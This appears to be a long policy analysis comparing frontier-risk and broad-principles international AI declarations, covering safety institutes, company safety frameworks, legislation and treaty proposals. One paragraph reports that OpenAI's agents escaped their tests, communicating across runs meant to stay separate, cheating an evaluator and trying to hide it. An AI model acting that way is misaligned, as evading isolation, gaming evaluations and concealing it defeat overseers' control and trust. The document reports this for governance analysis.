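The International AI Safety Report is the clearest case of a declaration process creating something new. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that ministers agreed at Bletchley to support the report and that Yoshua Bengio released a draft at the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. No other organisation was preparing a report of this kind for governments in 2023, so it probably would not exist, at least in this form, without the Bletchley summit.

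The International AI Safety Report's effect on decisions is less clear. The first edition did not get frontier risk into the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. The report has been more useful as a common reference. The November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), points out that many company frameworks do not explicitly link what a model can do to the harm it might cause in the real world. An official in a country without its own testing institute can raise that objection with a company without working it out alone.

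The broad-principles texts also created a scientific body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel. Governments had promised the Panel in the Global Digital Compact, so its link to those texts is at least as direct as the Safety Report's link to Bletchley.

The Panel published its first thematic brief, on the escape of OpenAI's agents, on 21 September 2026, the day of the Call for Control. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the agents had communicated across test runs that were meant to stay separate, and had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. A declaration about development and digital access thus led, two years later, to an official scientific account of a control failure at a frontier laboratory.

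The two scientific efforts overlap, and Bengio helps to lead both. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) complained that such projects had been "largely moving in isolation" and wanted the UN's Dialogue to connect them. She co-led a session of the Dialogue, so she had an interest in expanding its role, but governments with few experts would still find one agreed body of evidence easier to use than several.

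### The safety institutes and their network

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, but neither institute can be attributed to the Bletchley Declaration alone. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up in April, and the American one took its priorities from an executive order that President Biden had signed in October.

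Influence is easier to see in the countries that followed Britain. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something similar by October 2024. It concluded that the British process leading up to the summit had heavily influenced the British, American and Japanese institutes. Some of the others required little change. Singapore gave an existing research centre a new role, and the EU set up its AI Office as part of implementing the AI Act.

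The institutes also differed in size. Britain's had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff, even though most of the companies to be tested were in the United States. The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, so they could not stop the release of a model they found to be dangerous. Araujo and colleagues also report criticism that the institutes were too specialised, duplicated the work of standards bodies and risked their impartiality by being close to industry.

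Their international network is more clearly a product of the declarations, because leaders proposed it in Seoul in May 2024 and it met in San Francisco that November. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), written two months before the meeting, listed as members the ten countries and the EU that had signed the Seoul Statement of Intent. By the launch, Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy took part only through the EU.

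The institutes did test models. The British institute examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that in August the two companies agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release. These agreements were not legally binding. Jackson also reported that Britain and the United States had agreed in April to develop tests together to uphold what they had promised at Bletchley, which explicitly links the summit to later conduct.

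The word "safety" has since disappeared from most of these bodies' names. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The institute's consortium of more than 280 companies, public bodies and other organisations dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. Britain's institute now has "Security" in its name, and the network has become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

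However, much of the testing work seems to have continued under a new government that disliked the reasons for starting it. The American centre still evaluates frontier models, and the consortium has a task group on chemical and biological security, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reported. Finlay, who is sympathetic to broad principles, calls the network "one of the most tangible policy innovations" of the summits.

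A dispute in 2026 was a harder test of the promises made at Bletchley. The United States had backed the 2023 statement that governments would work together to test new models before release. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. That cut off Britain's institute, which had already gone without the latest version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

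The administration reversed its policy in October. American developers could again give the British institute early access, according to the Telegraph report cited by Rozen in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for the reversal and said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

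The 2023 statement did not protect British access when the US government wanted to end it, and the press accounts do not mention anyone invoking the statement. But Britain's well-funded institute, with its three years of experience, was presumably a large part of why access was worth restoring.

### The thresholds that governments did not set

Under the Seoul plan, ministers wanted proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready for consideration by the Paris summit of February 2025, but governments agreed on no thresholds there. The New Delhi Declaration did not take up the plan. When leaders asked in September 2026 for an institution to convene states once a model crossed a capability threshold, they still had no common threshold.

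In the meantime, the companies have written thresholds into their own frameworks. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, developers define tiers of systemic risk by what their models can do, and at least one tier must be above the capabilities of any current model. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in the same month with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a second version of that framework from July 2026.

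The companies' thresholds do not replace what ministers planned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies define their risk tiers and thresholds differently, test at different intervals and leave different safety margins between a worrying test result and the threshold. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that helps a beginner make a known pathogen, and another at a model that helps an expert make a new one. Both could truthfully report that they had not crossed their thresholds, and a health ministry would still not know which model was more dangerous.

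### How many companies published what they promised

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have published a safety framework. The deadline for publishing was the Paris summit. Sixteen of the companies signed in Seoul, and four joined later.

A common claim is that eight of the twenty companies broke their promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) repeats it, taking the figure from another source. The figure matches the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six companies had published no frontier safety policy by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document deals with severe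 risks from frontier models in the way the commitments require, so the count is eight on a strict reading, or six if these two documents are accepted.

The number of companies with policies for handling severe AI risks has barely changed. METR listed eleven in March 2025, including xAI, which had a draft, and later added Nvidia. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still found twelve in September 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, from November, cites a document called "IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework". IBM would be the thirteenth if that document sets out how it would handle severe risks.

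Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the twelve companies, had detailed policies before the Seoul summit, so its commitments can account for at most nine of the frameworks. The timing suggests that the deadline affected those nine. More than half of all the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the Safety Report's November update, and all but one of the twelve were on METR's list by March. Roughly half must therefore have come out in the first three months of the year, on either side of the Paris summit. The EU was drafting its Code at the time, which gave companies another reason to write such a document, but the Code had no February deadline.

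All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), published a framework, compared with only six of the other fourteen signatories. A similar gap appears in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored sixteen companies on the separate promises made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The Forum's members averaged 74.4 per cent, the other ten companies 40.7 per cent, and the whole group about 53 per cent. Large companies with policy staff and a reputation to protect seem to keep voluntary promises better than others do, regardless of who asked for them.

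The companies agreed to do more than publish a framework. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged that most of the original sixteen had not met every part of the commitment. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them, although Meta had published a framework and xAI had published a draft.

### Frameworks that weakened after publication

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. Zhu collected 43 versions and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next, checking whether each had changed in a way that mattered, for example in what it covered, who had to act or how firmly it was worded ("will" becoming "may"). Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

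Zhu also checked whether companies disclosed each change in their own announcements or lists of changes. Companies did not mention 30 per cent of the changes at all, and they either omitted or only vaguely described 64 per cent. The second figure was higher for weakenings (70 per cent) than for strengthenings (52 per cent).

These figures warrant some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of it row by row, and no other person coded the documents independently. There is also no natural rate of weakening to compare them with. A company that writes its first framework in a hurry may include procedures that turn out to be useless, and dropping those would count as removal. The gap between weakened and strengthened commitments in what companies announce is harder to explain innocently.

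In February 2026 Anthropic dropped even its strictest promise, to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its index gave no company better than a C+. Anthropic's change, however, is documented in its own published policy.

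*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes this kind of erosion to competition, because when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. All of these companies are still formally committed to the clause they signed in Seoul about stopping in extreme cases. But that clause seems to add little once a company has removed the equivalent promise from the policy its staff use.

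### Reports under the broad-principles texts

The nearest equivalent on the broad side is the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code. Twenty organisations answered its questionnaire in the first round, in 2025, which is more than the number of published safety frameworks, but the two figures measure different things. Any organisation that works with advanced AI may answer the questionnaire, so there is no list of those that failed to. The eight companies on the Seoul list that have not published a framework are easy to name. The Hiroshima answers describe what organisations already do, and nobody grades them.

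UNESCO's readiness assessments reach the most governments. According to UNESCO, more than 70 countries had begun or completed one by 2025. The assessment is probably useful for a ministry that has never listed its AI laws and skills in one place, and few of these countries would have carried it out in this form without the Recommendation. But a government can complete the assessment without fixing any of the gaps it identifies.

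Finlay, who runs Partnership on AI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, has made much the same criticism. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," she said when Partnership on AI announced a public record of what organisations do about those principles. "What it lacks is proof." The record is meant to follow up on actions promised at international summits, and it opens to the public in spring 2027. Until something like it exists, the frontier-focused commitments will remain easier to check than the broad principles, which is partly why their failures are better known.

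### Wording that became law

Legislators have borrowed from both kinds of text. The clearest example from the texts on broad principles is the OECD's definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The US Congress used almost the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

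The EU later adopted much of the OECD's definition of AI. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. In November 2023, while the EU was finishing its negotiations, OECD members revised their definition to describe a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The final Act drops the list and follows the OECD wording closely. EU legislators wrote in a recital that they wanted the definition to match the work of international organisations. The EU probably influenced the OECD's revision too, since most EU members belong to the OECD and knew what the Act would need. The Council of Europe's convention uses nearly identical language.

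A definition determines which software a law covers. For example, whether the AI Act applies to a program that ranks job applicants can depend on whether the program infers its rankings from data or only applies rules that a person wrote. But the EU would have regulated AI without the OECD, and the duties in the Act came mostly from EU institutions. The OECD text made laws in different places more compatible but had much less effect on how strict they are.

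On frontier risk, lawmakers have adopted a duty that companies had accepted at Seoul. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. In Europe, developers who sign the Code of Practice must keep a safety and security framework and send updates to the EU's AI Office. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with binding duties under the AI Act. Mistral AI signed the Code, accepting an obligation much like the one it did not meet after Seoul, though the Code does not require it to publish the framework.

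All of these rules resemble the Seoul commitments, with their thresholds, tests and planned safeguards. Zhang and colleagues credit the companies' frameworks with informing the laws. But Anthropic published the first such policy before the summit, in September 2023, after working on it with METR. Seoul seems to have increased the number of companies with these policies. Legislators in 2025 could therefore require something that twelve companies had already done, which is easier to defend against claims that it would be unworkable.

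The wording of the Seoul commitments also spread to China, with less effect. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that their language closely followed the Seoul commitments on testing for severe threats and on openness about model capabilities. Only one Chinese company signed the Seoul commitments at the summit. Three are now signatories, but none of them has published a framework. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

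Laws have fixed some weaknesses in the voluntary promises. The Seoul signatories did not have to explain changes to their frameworks, but a developer in California must publish a justification within thirty days of any material change. Zhu found that Anthropic now has a separate compliance document that repeats this duty almost word for word. He thinks the law requires the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it removed. California also requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The signatories of the Paris Call also promised to report serious incidents, but set no time limit.

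## How do researchers compare the two approaches?

Researchers compare frontier-focused and broad-principles declarations mostly by argument, because the effects of both are hard to measure. Those who favour a frontier focus tend to work on the governance of advanced AI and want governments to spend scarce diplomatic time on dangers that no other forum handles. Their critics, many of them philosophers, social scientists and campaigners, think this neglects people whom AI already harms. Others reject the choice between the two. Researchers also disagree about whether one institution or several should govern AI, and whether governments need a treaty instead of another declaration.

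### The case for a frontier focus

A model trained in California could help someone in another country make a pathogen, and the disease could then spread across borders. The Bletchley signatories called many AI risks "inherently international", and Wasil and Durgin found a similar view in joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists. In 2024 these scientists compared the cooperation needed on AI with the cooperation that had helped to avert nuclear war.

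Ordinary harms cross borders too, as when a company runs a biased hiring program from abroad. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, applies the same argument to data flows and the deployment of algorithms, and concludes that AI in general needs a global framework. The better argument for putting frontier risk first is that some harms, such as a pandemic, are much harder to repair than a job applicant's rejection, which a court can compensate.

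Governments would also have fewer developers to deal with under a frontier approach. Belfield argued in 2024 that frontier governance could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because only they could afford the chips and data centres. He thought AI easier to control in this respect than nuclear technology. Each item on the international list of nuclear dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A declaration on hiring software or facial recognition has to cover far more firms, including those that only use the technology.

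Belfield assumed that better models would keep needing much more computing power, and he accepted that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if developers found methods that needed less. Some developers already have. Regulators have often used 10²⁶ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations in training, as the threshold for extra scrutiny. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, places the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 near the frontier and reports that it needed about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one twenty-fifth of that threshold. The companies at the frontier may remain few, but more developers can build a model as capable as last year's leader, and a declaration signed only by the leading companies would not cover them.

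A narrow subject may also make it easier to agree on something specific. Before the 2025 Paris summit, Velasco argued in GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* that ministers and chief executives would skip a summit with no clear purpose because they already had the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several UN and OECD meetings to attend. Velasco added that those who came could not work seriously on five subjects at once, and that each host would find it harder to build on the last one's work. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, also from GovAI, credited the early summits with concrete progress that no other international forum had achieved.

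*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and succeeded partly because the subject was so well defined. But *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) notes that the Protocol also encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and that governments took decades to correct this. Concentrating on one danger could likewise make another worse in AI, for example if rules that kept dangerous models secret also stopped outsiders from checking them for bias.

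A narrow subject does not guarantee specific commitments either. Ministers in Seoul planned to set thresholds for severe risk, which is a narrow subject, but they never did.

### Present harms, and who defines safety

In 2023, before the Bletchley summit, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the technical research agenda then dominant in AI safety could not answer critical questions. Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. They noted reports that major AI companies were investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

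Lazar and Alondra Nelson wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes as seeing AI's risks in the context of the wider social systems around it. For example, developers promised shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call. An engineer can test whether such a mechanism works, but whether anyone will use it a week before a product launch depends on who has the authority, what a delay would cost and how the company treats people who raise the alarm.

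Lazar and Nelson thought their approach was necessary for limiting both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. They objected to a narrow idea of what safety involves.

In a speech at the time of the Bletchley summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objected that even this speech anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI". Critics like him think that adding discrimination to the list of safety risks is not enough.

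Supporters of a frontier focus reply that they are proposing a division of labour. Belfield says that other forms of AI and their governance matter too, and Velasco argues that many other forums already discuss them. It is unclear how far one kind of work displaces the other. The companies made their cuts while safety research was growing, but this does not show that one caused the other. The complaint is more convincing about a summit agenda, where time spent on pathogens leaves less time for predictive policing.

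Neglecting present harms could also weaken work on future ones. The Tech Policy Press article *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* is by one of two researchers who reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to the day the Bletchley summit opened. It warns that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who repair today's brittle systems. This focus may also persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and put off practical lawmakers who think the subject sounds like science fiction. The article recommends keeping unlikely catastrophes in view while giving more prominence to risks that people can already measure and reduce.

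Critics also object that a frontier focus lets a few governments and companies decide what "safety" means. Wasil and Durgin show that the Chinese technical standard that warns about self-copying models also lists content that violates "core socialist values" among the main security risks. A Chinese official and a British one could therefore sign the same sentence about safe AI while only the Chinese official took it to include censorship. Companies have reasons to prefer a definition that centres on future technical problems, since they employ most of the experts and such problems raise fewer questions about the products they sell now.

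Velasco responds that excluding companies would achieve less. She doubts that the Seoul safety commitments could have come out of a forum for governments, such as the G7. This is a good reason to invite companies to give evidence and make promises, but a weaker reason to let them help set the agenda.

The remaining objection is that frontier texts rest on disputed forecasts. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents thought it less likely, and there were no records of similar events from which to calculate the odds.

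Official opinion has been just as changeable. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were more mundane. The committee suggested that Britain hold a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Britain held a summit in 2023, but it was about frontier risk.

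Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They draw a comparison with the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This argument is strong for anyone who accepts the 10 per cent figure, but it will not persuade a sceptic who thinks the true figure is one in a million. The same reasoning could also justify spending money on almost any conceivable disaster. The break-ins of 2026 have made part of the debate less speculative, although how such an episode could lead to human extinction is still a matter of forecasting.

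### Legitimacy and vagueness

The main argument for broad declarations is that people who live with the effects of AI should have a say in its rules. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, from July 2026, warns that institutions created only in Washington and allied forums would serve "the members of the club" and leave everyone else to manage the consequences. The World Internet Conference report calls for the UN to be at the centre, with fair representation for countries at different levels of development.

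According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel found that the divide between countries also comes from their unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. Access to the technology is therefore not enough to close it. A government can buy cheap chatbots for every school and still have no influence over what they teach or which languages they handle well.

But wide membership can produce legitimate texts with little substance. CSIS judged the 2025 Paris statement the most inclusive of the first three summits' declarations but found comparatively few concrete actions in it. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* was harsher, accusing the summit of "boosterism". Counting governments is also an imperfect way to find out what people want, because governments' priorities differed from those of most other groups in the consultations before the UN's 2026 Dialogue.

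The best-known criticism of broad principles is that they are too vague to guide anyone. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noticed that AI principles had come to resemble those of medical ethics, and asked whether they could work as well. He thought not, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has:

- **A common aim.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a formal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company's main duty is to its shareholders.
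- **A professional history.** Doctors have had centuries to work out what good conduct is, often after terrible failures. AI developers come from many fields with different traditions.
- **Proven ways to turn principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees, and licensing bodies decide hard cases.
- **Strong accountability.** A negligent doctor can face sanctions from the profession as well as the courts.

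Mittelstadt also argued that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" hide real disagreement. Suppose 100 people from each of two districts apply for bank loans, and the bank's AI system correctly predicts that 60 from the first district and 40 from the second would repay. If the bank lends to exactly those people, everyone who would repay gets a loan, but the second district gets fewer loans. If it lends to 50 from each, the districts get equal shares, but ten people in the first who would have repaid are refused. Supporters of either policy could sign a declaration in favour of fair AI and disagree only when the bank had to choose.

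Vague principles may even do harm, in his view, because companies' promises to follow them give policymakers a reason to put off regulation.

Other researchers find principles more useful. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that principles are vague but suggests using them as a "North Star" for internal audits. A company would treat failure to meet a declared principle as a risk, and its auditors would look for such failures before the system went into use. *From What to How* (2019) compares the OECD Principles with several similar texts. It finds a large gap between principles and practice but argues that people from different fields would find it harder to design AI together without a common framework.

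This defence works only if somebody fills in the details. The bank's auditor can check the system against a definition of fairness, but the OECD Principles do not supply one, so the bank will probably choose whichever definition suits it. A legislature or regulator could choose instead, in which case the declaration has helped to put the subject on the agenda and left the difficult decision to national law.

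Mittelstadt's criticism also applies to frontier texts. "Severe risk" and "appropriate mitigations" are vague too, and developers of frontier models have no more of a common professional duty than other developers do. Citizens and governments do, however, disagree less about avoiding outcomes such as a pandemic than about what fairness means. Drafters of a frontier text must still decide how much risk is too much, but they can usually start from an agreed bad outcome.

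### Incident reporting as a test of the "false choice" view

Many researchers think governments do not need to choose between addressing present and future harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy that safety researchers have often treated as marginal. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting, held two weeks after the Bletchley summit, that brought safety researchers together with specialists in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between such groups but finds significant overlap in the outcomes they want.

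People who want the same outcomes can still compete for the same budget, so it is more useful to ask whether a particular measure helps with both kinds of harm. Incident reporting is a good candidate. Supporters of both approaches want it, and G7 leaders discussed it at Évian. According to the World Internet Conference report, which uses data from the OECD's incident monitor, documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of that increase may come from closer attention, but the figures give a sense of how many reports an international system might have to handle.

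Consider three cases:

1. An AI agent escapes from its test environment. The developer's logs show when and how, and a warning could help other companies to fix the same weakness within days.

2. A chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself. His family or doctor will probably know before the developer does, so the system must accept reports from the public. It can still use the same database and the same method of classifying incidents.

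3. A hiring program recommends 22 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 equally qualified women. No single rejection looks like an incident, and the women have no way of knowing what happened. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

Incident reporting helps in the first two cases but largely fails in the third. Mittelstadt noted in 2019 that developers may never see the effects of their design choices, and that the people concerned may not experience the harm directly. Finding this kind of discrimination requires regular audits, a separate measure with its own costs.

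A reporting system that serves both purposes would still need different procedures for each. At 7,900 incidents a year, it would receive about 22 reports a day, and a report of a near miss with a dangerous model could easily sit in the queue unless staff sorted cases by severity. Confidentiality rules would also have to differ, because a report about a security flaw should usually stay secret until the developer has fixed it, while publishing a report about discrimination lets victims claim compensation.

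The "false choice" view is right about some measures. Common classifications, whistleblower protection and public staff who understand AI help against both kinds of harm. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also wanted more data on how AI performs in real use, which would help with both. But other measures address only one kind. A limit on the size of training runs would not help the women whom the hiring program passed over, and a ban on social scoring would not stop anyone from making a pathogen. Governments still have to choose when measures like these compete for money or negotiating time.

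### One institution or several

Cihon and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a single international institution should govern AI or whether many could share the work. They used "fragmentation" to mean a patchwork of bodies with different scopes, members and rules. A closely related term is "regime complex", a network of three or more international regimes that deal with the same issue, have overlapping members and may interfere with one another. No body in such a network has authority over all the others.

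They looked at what had happened in trade, the environment and other fields, and found that the evidence pointed in different directions.

| Consideration | What it favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One institution | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
| Cost of taking part | One institution | Hundreds of environmental agreements, some overlapping, multiplied travel and reporting costs |
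| Speed and resilience | Several institutions | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months among 125 parties from 1986 |
| Breadth and depth | Several institutions | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the case | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies they preferred, over the protests of developing countries |
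| Coordination | Depends on the case | Separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but only after decades |

Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to produce the result one wants. The most successful examples have mostly been American, but weaker groups can also use it to get around an obstacle. Campaigners against landmines, for example, left a stalled negotiation and obtained a ban through a new forum. France did something similar in 2026, when it moved frontier safety from the main summit series to a much smaller meeting.

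AI governance now looks very much like a regime complex. Tanner and colleagues describe about six weeks in the summer of 2026 that included the G7 summit, the UN's Dialogue, two other UN-linked meetings in Geneva and China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. A large foreign ministry can send a team to every meeting, but a small one with two AI specialists has to choose, and its choice may determine whether it has any influence over frontier safety.

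Cihon and colleagues recommended watching, before trying to centralise, whether the bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. There has been some coordination. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw views of AI risk converging across forums, partly because the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report cover many of the same issues, from biosecurity to deepfake harassment. The bodies have done worse at filling gaps, since none has set common thresholds for frontier models.

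A central institution might not have done better. Cihon and colleagues warned that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation, because it would be hard to reform and would discourage other attempts. They also thought the real problem might be rivalry between powerful states, which a new organisation would not remove.

### Giving frontier safety to the summits and the wider agenda to the UN

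One proposed compromise is to keep several forums but give each a clearer role. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues set out the most detailed version in early 2025. The group of thirty included academics in Britain, China and Canada and staff of Google DeepMind, though not all agreed with every recommendation. The group proposed that the summits concentrate on advanced AI and work regularly with the UN, which had the broader mandate under the Global Digital Compact.

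Researchers considered three possible subjects for the summits. Covering safety alone would allow focused progress but might seem too negative. Adding the benefits of advanced AI would attract more countries, as in Seoul. Adding general AI issues, as France was about to do, could draw the summits into disputes over issues such as how to regulate social media.

They proposed two tracks. The first would bring together the leading companies and those countries with strong AI capabilities, expertise or regulation to deal with the governance of advanced AI. On the second, a wider group of countries would discuss AI in the public interest. Three successive hosts would plan together so that each summit continued the work of the last. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down AI Safety* also favours combining broad and specialised discussions, on the grounds that people currently mean very different things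 by AI safety.

This arrangement would protect frontier work from a host with other priorities, but it would also create a hierarchy. Only members of the first track could bid to host a summit, and they would choose the host. They would also form the committee that runs the series and could propose which countries to invite to the second track. A country with no AI industry might qualify for the first track through its regulations. Otherwise it could take part in discussions but would have little control over the summits, an imbalance much like the one that supporters of broad declarations object to.

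The New Delhi summit went in the opposite direction, involving more countries and focusing less on frontier AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update published in July, noted that governments had announced hosts through 2028 but that the series still relied on informal arrangements and host-set agendas. It again argued for two tracks, so that wider participation would not reduce work on frontier AI.

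After the 2025 Paris summit, several European government officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, and would rather use the UN's panel and compact and the OECD-hosted Global Partnership on AI. The World Internet Conference report also proposes putting safety, including major global risks, under a UN-centred framework. Zeng Yi, who co-led that report, was one of the thirty people who wrote the 2025 memo, so researchers do not divide neatly into supporters of the summits and supporters of the UN.

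The subjects also overlap. The UN's panel already studies loss of control, and its findings would clearly help any group negotiating on frontier models. The work could perhaps be divided by task, with the UN collecting evidence and a smaller group negotiating commitments. Both would have to last long enough to do this, and neither looks secure, since the summits have only an improvised secretariat and the UN's Dialogue has a mandate for just one more meeting.

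### Proposals for a treaty

Some researchers think no declaration can be enough, because a developer that stops voluntarily gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States paused alone, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would promote research, share AI's benefits, develop safeguards and check that countries followed them. A second agreement would allow only countries that met these safeguards to import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a material reason to comply, which no declaration has done. The plan also joins the two approaches by making access to the technology a reward for accepting safety rules. Its weakness is that a country able to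 make good chips itself would have less reason to join.

Scher and colleagues go much further. They propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. It would work roughly as follows:

- No one could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below what several existing models needed. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring.
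- Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
- Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, at first by having continuous physical access to them.
- Governments would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms could otherwise make models more capable without larger training runs.

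The paper admits that this would give up useful technology, cost industry a great deal, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It considers all of this preferable to a race. Someone who puts the risk of extinction far below 10 per cent could reasonably disagree, particularly about the limits on research.

Cihon and colleagues point out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If negotiations on an AI treaty began in 2027 and moved at the same pace, the treaty would take effect in 2038. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for automating AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. If those forecasts are even roughly right, a treaty negotiated at that pace would come too late.

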